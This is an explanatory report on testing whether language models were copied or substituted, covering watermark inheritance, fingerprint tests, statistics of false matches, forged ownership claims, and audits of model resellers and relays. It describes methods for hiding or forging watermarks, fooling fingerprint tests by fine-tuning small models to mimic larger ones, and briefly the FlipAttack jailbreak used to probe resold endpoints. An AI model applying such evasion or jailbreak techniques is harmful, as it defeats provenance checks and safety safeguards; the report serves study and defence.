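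The choice of controls explains part of this failure. Three of the four come from the victim's developer, and the one with the highest score is a smaller model from the victim's series. These three never trained on the 1,000 answers, but they are still related to the victim. A real investigation could easily face the same difficulty, since a suspect's developer may have started from a published model related to the victim.

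Comparing each surrogate with its starting model is more informative. QEDKS raised agreement from 0.278 to 0.467, much too large a change to be chance, while SeqKD and SODA left it roughly unchanged. So a tester who knew the suspect's starting model could have found evidence of training in the QEDKS case. That evidence would not prove that the victim supplied the data, because training on other good answers might have had a similar effect.

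QEDKS also trained its surrogate more intensively, with ten times SeqKD's learning rate and about 125 weight updates, compared with SeqKD's 31. The original radioactivity experiment used 3,000 updates. SeqKD's surrogate still didn't write like the victim after training, so when a test failed to connect the two, there was very little to detect.

### Rewriting the answers before training

An extractor who suspects a watermark can rewrite the victim's answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried this with SeqKD and the benchmark's Llama models, using a paraphrasing program or machine translation into French and back. The table gives the results for the radioactivity watermark.

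| Training answers | p-value | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.90 | 58.29 | 0.374 |
| Watermarked | 0.31 | 58.05 | 0.377 |
| Watermarked, then paraphrased | 0.53 | 56.05 | 0.173 |
| Watermarked, then translated and translated back | 0.80 | 48.62 | 0.088 |

The p-value before rewriting was 0.31, which is not evidence of a watermark. Paraphrasing and translation both moved it back towards that of the unmarked surrogate, but this is little evidence about whether rewriting can hide a signal that the owner would otherwise have detected. Antidistillation fingerprinting gave a p-value of 1 throughout. GINSEW's scores stayed near zero, rising after paraphrasing and falling after translation.

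The damage to the surrogate is clearer. Both methods cut its fidelity by more than half, and translation lowered its accuracy by over nine percentage points. The surrogate's starting model probably had a fidelity of about 0.34 before any training, so an extractor would have had higher fidelity without training than after training on the rewritten answers.

Pan and colleagues better show how much rewriting can weaken a watermark, because their surrogates had inherited a strong one. With a two-token window, paraphrasing the training data raised the green-list p-value for Llama-7B from 10⁻²³ to 0.86, making the watermark undetectable. With a one-token window and 30,000 tokens of text, the p-value rose from 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10⁻⁷, so the owner could still identify the surrogate.

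Here too, paraphrasing reduced how much the extractor's model improved from training. On MT-Bench, which scores written answers out of 10, Llama-7B scored 2.64 before training and 4.11 after training on answers with the two-token watermark. Paraphrasing the answers lowered the second score to 3.27, so the model kept a little under half of the improvement. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B ended up well below its original score.

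Pan and colleagues also found a way to hide the watermark without rewriting anything. The extractor trains the surrogate on the watermarked answers, then compares its token probabilities with those from before training. The watermark favours the same tokens whenever the window is the same, while the knowledge the surrogate has learned changes the probabilities differently from context to context. Averaging the changes over many contexts that end in the same words therefore cancels most of the knowledge's effect and leaves an estimate of the green list. The extractor then lowers the scores of those tokens whenever the surrogate writes.

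This also raised the two-token p-value to 0.86, but the MT-Bench score was 3.99, almost as high as without any disguise. Preparation took 3.6 hours on eight processors, compared with 31.8 hours for paraphrasing. But the correction acts only while the surrogate is generating text, and the learned habits remain in its weights. An owner who obtained those weights, for instance through a court, could run the surrogate without the correction and test it again.

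Extractors who train on outputs from several victims may weaken the watermark signal unintentionally. When Pan and colleagues trained one surrogate on 100,000 answers from each of two victims, one with a green-list watermark and the other with SynthID-Text, the first watermark's p-value rose from 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸ and the second's from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Two green-list watermarks with opposite keys cancelled each other out. With randomly chosen keys, detection became steadily harder as the number of victims grew, while the surrogate performed as well as before.

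### From 1,000 queries to millions

Providers have described extraction campaigns of millions of exchanges, thousands of times larger than those in MEA-Bench. The small number of queries only partly explains why the benchmark found so little. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, about 1,000 watermarked pairs among 100,000 were enough for a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ from text alone. But the owner had kept the pairs and could ask the surrogate the same questions, the watermark's window was two tokens long, and the surrogate went through its training data three times.

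MEA-Bench tested the surrogates on new prompts and gave the radioactivity watermark a four-token window and a weaker bias (δ = 2 instead of 3). A window that long had left almost no inherited signal even in surrogates trained entirely on watermarked text. The benchmark's fingerprinting settings were closer to the originals, with the same strength and a two-token window, but Xu and colleagues had used over seven times as many answers, all on one kind of problem. Their surrogate was trained on the same phrases repeatedly, whereas the benchmark's 1,000 queries covered every subject.

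A larger campaign should help the owner in some respects. Common windows would recur far more often, and an extractor who wants real ability from the answers has to train on them long enough to gain it. Zhao and colleagues found that the quality of their surrogates and the strength of the inherited wave rose together during training. SeqKD's surrogate in the benchmark gained almost nothing from its victim, so it is a poor guide to how a surrogate that gained a great deal would behave.

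But the developer behind a large campaign probably has a lot of other data. Sixteen million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would total 16 billion tokens, which could be most of a fine-tuning dataset but only 0.8 per cent of a pretraining dataset of two trillion tokens. That is well below the 10 per cent that Sander and colleagues needed when they had only the suspect's text and hadn't kept the extractor's answers. Later training on other data would weaken the signal further. The largest of these experiments used 200,000 answers, so it is unknown how these effects balance out in a campaign of millions.

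A provider can improve its chances of detecting copying by keeping the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, even if it can't tell which ones an extractor used. Sander and colleagues used collections of saved text to test a surrogate whose training data was 5 per cent watermarked. When only 0.1 per cent of a collection had been used to train the surrogate, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁶, and at 10 per cent it was below 10⁻³⁰. These tests required the suspect's weights, which a company accused of copying is unlikely to hand over voluntarily.

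## How a match can mislead: chance, common sources and forged evidence

Suppose an owner who planted no signal in their model sends 50 probes to a suspect model. Unrelated models match the owner's model on 20 per cent of the probes, or 10 on average, and the suspect matches it on 22 of the 50.

### The chance of 22 matches in 50

If each probe has a 20 per cent chance of a match, the binomial formula used for planted answers and watermarks gives an innocent model about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching at least 22 times. This figure is right only if the probes are independent and 20 per cent is the correct rate for this suspect.

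Probes are not independent if a match on one makes a match on another more likely. Suppose the owner really has 25 questions, each in two wordings, and a model that matches on one wording always matches on the other. The result is then 11 matches in 25 trials, and the probability rises to 0.0056, or about 1 in 180. The overlap is usually harder to spot. Matches on ten questions about minor physicists might all depend on whether a developer trained on the same biographical dictionary. The owner can check for overlap by measuring how much the number of matches varies among unrelated models. With independent probes, the standard deviation would be about 2.8, so a much larger spread means the formula overstates the evidence.

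More probes of the same kind may not help much. Godinot and colleagues found that most classifier fingerprints improved up to 50 or 100 queries and then levelled off. ModelDiff and SAC got worse between 100 and 400 queries.

An error in the assumed match rate can mislead even more. If innocent models like the suspect match on 30 per cent of probes instead of 20, they reach 22 matches 2.5 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, they reach it a third of the time. Averaging can hide this error, because a group of control models (models known not to derive from the victim) may average 20 per cent when half of them match on 10 per cent of probes and half on 30.

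The owner can avoid the formula by ranking the suspect among the controls. An innocent suspect of the same kind as 19 controls has a 1 in 20 chance of having the most matches. With 19 controls, ranking alone therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however many probes the owner sends. Nasery and colleagues checked their planted answers on 14 public models from other lineages, so ranking could give them a p-value no lower than about 0.07. They could justify much smaller values because they chose the planted answers at random.

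### How many flagged models are copies

Even a correct p-value is not the probability that the suspect is innocent. Suppose an owner scans 1,000 models, of which 10 are copies, using a test with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The test flags 8 copies and about 50 of the 990 innocent models, so only 14 per cent of the flagged models are copies. In general,

odds that a flagged model is a copy = (copies / innocent models) × (power / false-alarm rate)

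Here the odds of copying are (10/990) × (0.8/0.05), or about 1 to 6. If other evidence, such as records of a leak, had already put the probability of copying at 50 per cent, the same test result would raise it to 94 per cent.

A threshold of 22 matches in 50 does much better if the assumptions hold. If copies match on half the probes, the test detects 84 per cent of them. If innocent models match on 20 per cent, a scan of the same 1,000 models flags about 8 copies and usually no innocent models. If innocent models actually match on 30 per cent, the scan still flags about 8 copies, but also about 25 innocent models.

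Retesting flagged models with new probes removes many false alarms that arose by chance. It does not help when an innocent model resembles the victim for a lasting reason, such as shared training data. *LiteGuard* (2026) recommends treating a fingerprint match as preliminary evidence from a screening tool, since a false accusation can cause legal costs and damage reputations.

### Innocent reasons for agreement

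Shared mistakes are useful for detecting copied models, but unrelated language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

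Accurate models shared even more of their mistakes. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' regression predicts 74 per cent agreement between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Controls should be about as accurate as the suspect, because weaker models would make the rate of innocent matches look too low.

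*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping internet data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as causes. But the correlations exaggerate the resemblance, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors.

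**A common base model.** If two developers fine-tune the same published model, their versions will agree more than unrelated models do, even if neither copied the other. The right controls are the base model and other developers' versions of it. If the suspect agrees with these as much as with the victim, the match does not show that the suspect came from the victim.

Developers do not always disclose which base model they used. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A tester who used one as an unrelated control for the other could badly misjudge how often unrelated models match.

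*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares a suspect model with control models as well as with its possible parent. The test uses short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess and compares only the first token of each answer. It identifies a model as the suspect's parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more than with every control. In benchmarks of more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 per cent of the links that the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all real links. A smaller share of the reported links would be real in a scan where copies were rarer than in the benchmarks.

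**Common public data.** Two models may give the same wrong answer because their developers trained them on the same website, including its errors. The tester needs controls from other developers who probably used similar data, and can drop any test question whose wrong answer appears online. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) avoids ordinary questions for this reason. The owner alters each question until their own model gives an unlikely answer chosen in advance. This method needs controls too, because the altered question might also lead an unrelated model to that answer.

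**Victim outputs in web data.** People post chatbots' answers online, and developers collect web pages as training data. A suspect could therefore learn the victim's phrases and mistakes, and perhaps traces of its watermark, even if the suspect's developer never queried the victim. The best controls are models that other developers trained on web pages from the same period as the suspect's. Models trained before the victim's release could not have learned from its outputs, so comparing the suspect only with them would make these similarities look like evidence of copying.

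Unpublished answers that the victim gave only to suspicious accounts are better probes in this case. If the suspect matches them much more often than the controls do, public web text is an unlikely explanation. The suspect's developer might still have bought the answers from someone else without knowing where they came from.

### Accusers who choose their probes dishonestly

An accuser can also forge a match. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* how to make an innocent image classifier look stolen. The accuser prepares images that many independent classifiers will mislabel in the same way, then presents them as the fingerprint of one model. This requires data similar to the suspect model's training data, but no access to the model itself.

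The table gives their results for Lukas and colleagues' conferrable examples, as the percentage of 100 probes on which each model gave the expected wrong label. The accuser's model and the innocent suspect had different designs and training data.

| Suspect's task | Unrelated models, honest probes (highest) | Real copies, honest probes (lowest) | Innocent suspect, dishonest probes |
|---|---|---|---|
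| CIFAR-10 photographs | 28 | 87 | 94 |
| ImageNet photographs | 14 | 46 | 73 |
| Faces (Amazon Rekognition) | 21 | 36 | 68 |

In all three cases, the innocent suspect matched more often than a real copy did on honest probes. The Amazon result is less striking because the task had only two labels, so any mistake counted as a match. Liu and colleagues tested six ownership schemes, including dataset inference, and the false claims succeeded against all six when the threshold was halfway between unrelated models and copies.

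One safeguard against forged evidence is for the owner to register the model and its probes with a third party beforehand. The owner deposits a commitment, which is a code calculated from the model and probes. The code keeps them secret but prevents the owner from changing them later. The third party records the date, so an accuser cannot design probes around a rival's model after it appears.

Registration alone does not stop the false claims in the table, because the accuser can prepare the probes for them before the suspect model exists. Liu and colleagues propose that a judge also train several independent models and test them with the registered probes. If these models also test as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. Registration is still needed, because without it an accuser could design probes that match only the suspect, and testing the judge's models would not expose the false claim.

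The judge could instead generate the probes from the registered model once a dispute begins. This would not protect dataset inference, because the accuser could have manipulated the training data beforehand. Liu and colleagues also recommend limiting how often anyone can bring a claim, since an accuser might use repeated claims to learn how the judge's models behave. Like other testers, a judge could not afford to train independent frontier language models.

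Adversarial training can partly protect a suspect model from false claims. When Liu and colleagues used it on the CIFAR-10 suspect, matches fell from 94 to 33 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent. *FIT-Print* (2025) also demonstrates false claims, against three fingerprint tests, and proposes fingerprints that aim at a specified target as a remedy.

### Forged watermarks

A watermark in a text does not prove that the key's owner produced the text, because it can be forged. Pan and colleagues estimated a watermark from a surrogate model in order to hide it. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) adapts their method to add the watermark to another model's text. The forger needs control of an open model and about 10,000 of the victim model's answers, but not the key, the victim's probabilities or details of the watermark's design.

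An and colleagues set the detector's threshold for a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When the watermark was a green-list one and both victim and forger were Llama models, the detector accepted 70 to 99 per cent of the forgeries, depending on the models and the writing task. It accepted only 68 to 82 per cent of the victims' own texts. When the victim was from a different family (GPT-OSS 20B or Phi-4), the detector accepted 43 to 55 per cent of the forgeries.

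The SynthID-Text detector accepted 84 to 89 per cent of forgeries in creative writing but only 6 to 13 per cent in book reports, about the same rate as for text with no watermark.

The detector in this experiment also flagged 8 to 14 per cent of ordinary Llama texts as carrying the green-list watermark, although its threshold should have limited this to 1 per cent. An owner who relied on the 1 per cent figure would greatly underestimate the risk of a false alarm.

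How much a forgery matters depends on the accusation. The forger had to train on the victim's answers, so a forged watermark is still evidence that someone collected them. But it is poor evidence that an endpoint relays the victim's model, or that the model wrote a particular text. Forged text on public websites could also end up in an innocent developer's training data. In a dispute, a neutral party should collect the suspect's answers, because whoever holds the key can add the watermark to any text.

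An and colleagues call for cryptographic methods that tie a text to the model that wrote it, but do not offer a specific defence. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* studies how to detect forgeries.

### Hiding a fingerprint

A thief who runs a stolen model can try to prevent a match. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprint methods against a thief who has the weights, controls the service and knows how the method works, but does not know the secret probes. For eight methods, every probe failed to produce a match. For the other two, 94 and 65 per cent of probes failed.

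The eight included Instructional Fingerprinting, ProFlingo and the plausible planted answers from Nasery's own earlier work. These methods had survived ordinary fine-tuning in at least some models, but fine-tuning is not an attempt to hide a fingerprint. The attacks exploited general weaknesses, such as prompts that look unnatural and checks that require an exact answer. They did little harm to the model's quality. The best attacks against Instructional Fingerprinting reduced average benchmark performance by less than 5 per cent.

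The owner can accept looser matches. With Instructional Fingerprinting, the simplest attack blocked 80 per cent of probes when the owner required the reply to begin with the expected answer, but only 38 per cent when the answer's keyword could appear anywhere in the reply. Stronger attacks defeated the looser check too. An innocent model is also more likely to pass a looser check, so the owner has to measure the false-alarm rate again.

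*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fingerprint for cases where the thief controls the whole service. The method places distinctive features in both the model and an external module, corrects errors in the replies and accepts answers similar to the expected ones.

### Imitating a more expensive model

A provider that substitutes a cheaper model wants its answers to match the reference. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) fine-tuned small models to pass as larger ones. Their method, GhostPrint, assumes that the provider can modify the small model, obtain answers from the large one, and learn which test the customer uses and what kind of prompts it sends, but the provider does not need the exact prompts.

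The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each test accepted the small model as the large one, before and after this training. The text classifier learns to tell the two models apart by their writing.

| Small model posing as large model | LLMmap | Text classifier | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12; 95 | 7; 59 | 7; 23 |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4; 76 | 7; 71 | 33; 40 |
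| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6; 80 | 29; 64 | 43; 60 |

LLMmap was the easiest to fool, perhaps because the provider only has to imitate answers to its few published questions. The MMD test was harder to fool, but its results are less precise. They are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each probably comes from 30 attempts, and the increase for Qwen2 may reflect only two attempts.

Imitating a model from another family was harder. Zhang and colleagues tried two such imitations. LLMmap accepted them in 0 and 6 per cent of attempts respectively, and the MMD test in 33 and 7 per cent, but the text classifier accepted both in more than 95 per cent.

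Zhang and colleagues explain the results with a simplified mathematical model of one layer. A small adjustment to the layer's weights cannot reproduce a larger model's behaviour on every input, but it can come close on a narrow range of inputs. Keeping the exact prompts secret is therefore not enough if the provider can guess what they will be like. It is safer for the customer to vary the kinds of prompts and check whether the answers are correct. The Gemma imitation passed LLMmap slightly more often than the genuine 7B model, but solved only 9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, while the genuine model solved 50 per cent.

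## Audits of commercial services and public cases

In an audit of a commercial service, unlike in a controlled experiment, usually only the provider knows which model is behind each endpoint, so the auditors cannot check whether their test flagged the right endpoints. They can report how many endpoints differ from the reference and by how much, but to learn why, they need other evidence, such as an admission or the model weights.

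### Llama endpoints in 2024

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used Model Equality Testing to check 31 endpoints from nine companies. The endpoints served four Meta models, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The researchers generated reference answers from Meta's published weights and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision model and the 16-bit version.

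Gao and colleagues asked every endpoint to continue fragments of Wikipedia articles, and also gave the endpoints for the 8B models programming tasks and chat requests. They requested temperature 1 and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. They ran each test on ten separate samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and failed an endpoint if at least half of the runs rejected it. A test with one set of prompts cost less than $1 on the most expensive endpoint, and all three sets cost less than $0.02 in total on the cheapest.

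Eleven endpoints failed.

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

If all 31 endpoints had matched Meta's weights, false alarms should have caused less than one failure on average, so chance does not explain the eleven failures. Eight endpoints failed on the Wikipedia prompts, and three more failed on the programming and chat prompts. The 70B endpoints were not tested on the programming and chat prompts, so the true number of mismatched endpoints may be higher.

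A service can fail the test even if the company has not substituted another model. Gao and colleagues published three of Perplexity's continuations of a fragment about a book of interviews, and all three gave the publisher and year as St. Martin's Press, 1988. Of three continuations from Meta's weights, two gave other details and one gave none. The researchers concluded that Perplexity's answers varied less than they should. Sampling at a lower temperature than the customer requested would have that effect, even with the right weights.

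The size of a difference does not show whether a provider has substituted another model either. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version (an MMD of 0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A change of settings can have as large an effect, so this result does not make it likely that Perplexity was serving GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A pass also doesn't show that a company served the weights unaltered. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could change the answers. Fireworks AI reused stored answers for similar prompts, and Together.ai quantized its models, yet all four Together.ai endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai. The paper discloses this and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication. The researchers also released their code and the answers they collected, so others can repeat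 the analysis.

Anyscale withdrew its endpoints in August 2024, and the other companies could have changed their software since the audits, so these results are not a reliable guide to their current services.

### Resellers used in published research

*Real Money, Fake Models*, first released in March 2026 and since revised, examines "shadow APIs". These services sell access to closed models without disclosing how they obtain it, often in countries that the models' developers do not serve.

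The researchers found these resellers through academic papers. They started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 used at least one reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses and found more projects and more resellers, bringing the total to 17 services and 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since shut down.

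Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H. They tested eight models on each, or 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap matched 11 endpoints (45.83 per cent) to a model other than the advertised one. It matched another three (12.50 per cent) to the advertised model, but their answers were more than 25 per cent further from that model's stored signature than the official endpoint's answers. The table gives the closest match for each endpoint and marks those three "distant".

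| Advertised model | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as advertised | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as advertised |
| GPT-5-mini | as advertised, distant | as advertised | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | as advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | as advertised, distant | as advertised | as advertised |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | as advertised | as advertised | as advertised |
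| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as advertised, distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as advertised | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of the mismatches are consistent with a reseller cutting costs. DeepSeek-Reasoner reasons before it answers and DeepSeek-Chat does not, so serving DeepSeek-Chat instead saves tokens. A benchmark also supports the fingerprint result for Reseller A's version of DeepSeek-Reasoner, which scored 38.89 percentage points below the official one on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

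Four of the 11 mismatches are harder to explain as fraud because they point to a larger or newer model than the customer asked for, which a reseller would have little reason to supply. LLMmap may have confused related models, as it did in earlier experiments.

LLMmap's match of the two resold GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, is also doubtful. On AIME 2025 the endpoints scored 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, solved 3.33 per cent of the problems when the researchers ran it. They suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the advertised model on standard tests, but a model as small as GLM-4-9B would be very unlikely to do so on this one. The endpoints were also at distances of 20.88 and 23.50 from the GLM-4-9B signature, while the official GPT-5 was 13.14 from its own. They may have served a model for which LLMmap had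 no signature, or GPT-5 with unusual settings.

The likely number of false alarms among the 11 mismatches depends on LLMmap's false-alarm rate, and estimates of that rate differ. The researchers tested LLMmap on three honest endpoints of their own and got false alarms in 3 per cent of trials. Fang and colleagues got false alarms on 5 of 16 honest endpoints. A group of 24 honest endpoints would produce about one mismatch at the first rate and seven or eight at the second. LLMmap correctly matched all eight official endpoints in the reseller audit, which supports the lower rate. But an honest reseller may add a system prompt or change the temperature, and when Fang and colleagues varied such settings, LLMmap wrongly flagged 19 of 30 honest endpoints.

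### Different behaviour and different models

The largest drop in accuracy was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which LLMmap identified as genuine. The official version answered 83.82 per cent of questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams, while the versions from the three resellers averaged about 37 per cent. The resellers' versions also scored 40 to 43 points below the official version on a test of legal reasoning.

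The researchers conjecture that the resellers served the real model but disabled or sharply limited its reasoning. They add that a reseller could truncate or rewrite prompts before passing them on. The three resellers' answers matched the official ones in nearly the same share of cases (49.57 to 49.65 per cent), so the cause may be something they had in common, such as a supplier, but accuracy scores alone cannot identify it.

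For this reason the researchers distinguish between endpoints that behave differently from the official one and endpoints that serve another model. Lower accuracy, a failed Model Equality Test or erratic response times show only that an endpoint differs from the official one in that respect. The researchers speak of evidence for substitution only when a fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat even that match as support, not proof. When a reseller sells such an endpoint under the advertised model's name, they call it a "deceptive model claim", whether or not the reseller intended to deceive.

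The distinction is useful, but it depends heavily on LLMmap. Under this rule, the GPT-5 endpoints that did nearly as well as the original count as evidence of substitution, but the Gemini endpoints that failed most medical questions do not.

Accuracy on a single benchmark can also fail to reveal a substitution. Reseller H's GPT-4o-mini endpoint matched Qwen2.5-7B, so the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B directly. It scored 42.93 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61 per cent. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33 per cent and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44 per cent.

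Model Equality Testing found a statistically significant difference in 40 of the 66 comparisons between resold and official endpoints. This is good evidence that many of the resold endpoints behaved differently from the official ones, but poor evidence about which model they served. When Fang and colleagues varied the settings, the same test also flagged 29 of 30 endpoints that served the claimed model.

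The researchers tried FlipAttack, a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request by reversing its text, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. On one benchmark, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions scored about 0.67. Published research that tested the model's safety through one of these resellers would have underestimated the risk from the official version, whether or not the reseller had substituted another model.

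The audit covered three of the 17 resellers over four months, and the researchers do not extend its results to the other 14.

### Relays that sell newer models

Fang and colleagues used their test of obscure facts to audit 42 endpoints on 11 relay platforms. The test flagged 12 endpoints, 10 of which were advertised as one of two Claude models.

| Advertised model | Endpoints tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
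| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 0 |

The two Claude models were the most expensive of the six, so relays had the most to gain from replacing them. The test is less likely than LLMmap or Model Equality Testing to flag honest differences as substitutions. It flagged none of nine quantized endpoints and none of the 30 honest endpoints with varied settings.

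The 12 flagged endpoints deviated by different amounts. On one platform, Claude Opus departed from the reference answers on 47.9 per cent of questions and Claude Sonnet on 43.8 per cent. Both rates are within the range Fang and colleagues had measured between different known models, so complete substitution would explain them. On a second platform the rates were 19.7 and 13.4 per cent, which a mixture of genuine and substitute answers could produce. Two other Opus endpoints, at 8.2 and 9.0 per cent, were close to the threshold. The official endpoint departed from its own stored answers 4.3 per cent of the time for Opus and 1.3 per cent for Sonnet. Fang and colleagues measured the first two platforms three times but the rest only once.

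Seven platforms sold both Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet at a lower and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. It flagged the cheaper version of Sonnet on two and the more expensive version on one. Comparing two versions on the same platform rules out some differences between companies, but a platform might still have added instructions to only one version.

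*What the Middleman Delivers* covers 20 relays that advertised GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the developers, and the rest charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and at least two cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared each relay's accuracy with the official endpoint's.

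In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the others were flagged. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the relays were not a random sample. In the reseller audit, too, price did not predict how much accuracy fell.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. They flagged nine combinations both times, five only the first time and two only the second. Most of the flags that disappeared had been for small differences, but some relays changed a great deal. The table shows how many percentage points five relays scored below the official endpoint.

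| Relay | Advertised model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| R20 | Claude Opus 5 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| R11 | Claude Opus 5 | 57.4 | 28.0 |
| R17 | GPT-6 Astra | 24.0 | 3.2 |
| R08 | GPT-6 Astra | 18.4 | 0.8 |
| R02 | GPT-6 Astra | −2.4 | 24.8 |

Relay R02 charged the official price and did slightly better than the official endpoint in the first round, so a single audit at that point would have cleared it. In the second round, it returned some answers saying that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and the 2026 Super Bowl had not taken place, and other answers to the same questions that were correct. Sending some requests to a model with older training data would produce this mix.

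Some of the flags may be due to long hidden instructions that lowered the relays' accuracy, rather than to a change of model. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official endpoint counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted more than 4,400. The relays may have added a long system prompt to every request, or they may have inflated the count. Six relays had at least one flag in both rounds, and five of them reported more than 4,000 extra tokens for at least one model. In an early pilot, removing an instruction about when to refuse raised Claude Opus 5's score from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40.

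These causes are hard to separate for relay R10. It fell about 20 points short on Claude Opus 5 in both rounds, which looks like steady substitution. But it also reported about 59,500 extra input tokens per request, and its answers referred to disabled tools, as if the relay were passing the questions through a coding assistant. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* says that black-box tests in general cannot distinguish a substituted model from added tools or document searches.

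Both audits of newer models keep the relays' names private, so their operators have had no public accusation to confirm or deny.

### The miqu leak

In two public cases from 2024, people could examine the suspect model's files as well as its answers, and someone eventually confirmed the connection.

The first began in late January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes why users suspected that it came from Mistral, a French developer. The model used Mistral's prompt format, the layout for requests to a model, and its name could be short for "Mistral quantized". It also did unusually well on benchmarks and came close to GPT-4 on one of them. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it outscored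 the company's own Mistral Medium on some tests.

The benchmark scores were the only evidence from outputs. They measured how many answers were right, which was not enough to identify the model. At most they narrowed the list of possible developers, because few organisations could have trained an open model that strong at the time. The prompt format was a more specific clue, but any developer can adopt it. Comparing the model's individual wrong answers with those from Mistral's own service would have been a better test.

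Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, admitted that miqu was a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. It is unclear from VentureBeat's account whether Mistral used the watermark to trace the leak. Mensch also said that Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2. A fingerprint test could therefore have linked miqu to Llama 2 as well, and a tester unaware of this might have named the wrong owner.

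### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

The second case concerned Llama3-V, a model for images and text that a team at Stanford University announced on 29 May 2024. Suspicion began with its files. In the public post *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, a user called pzc163 accused the team of using exactly the same structure and code as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

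The outputs then provided much more distinctive evidence than in the miqu case. The MiniCPM developers had trained their model to read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of ancient Chinese manuscripts, using data they had scanned and labelled themselves and never published. TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model* quotes Liu, a member of Tsinghua's model team, as saying that Llama3-V could also read the slips and made the same errors as MiniCPM.

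The slips thus served as secret probes, although nobody had planned them for that purpose. Because the data was unpublished, a shared public source could not explain the match.

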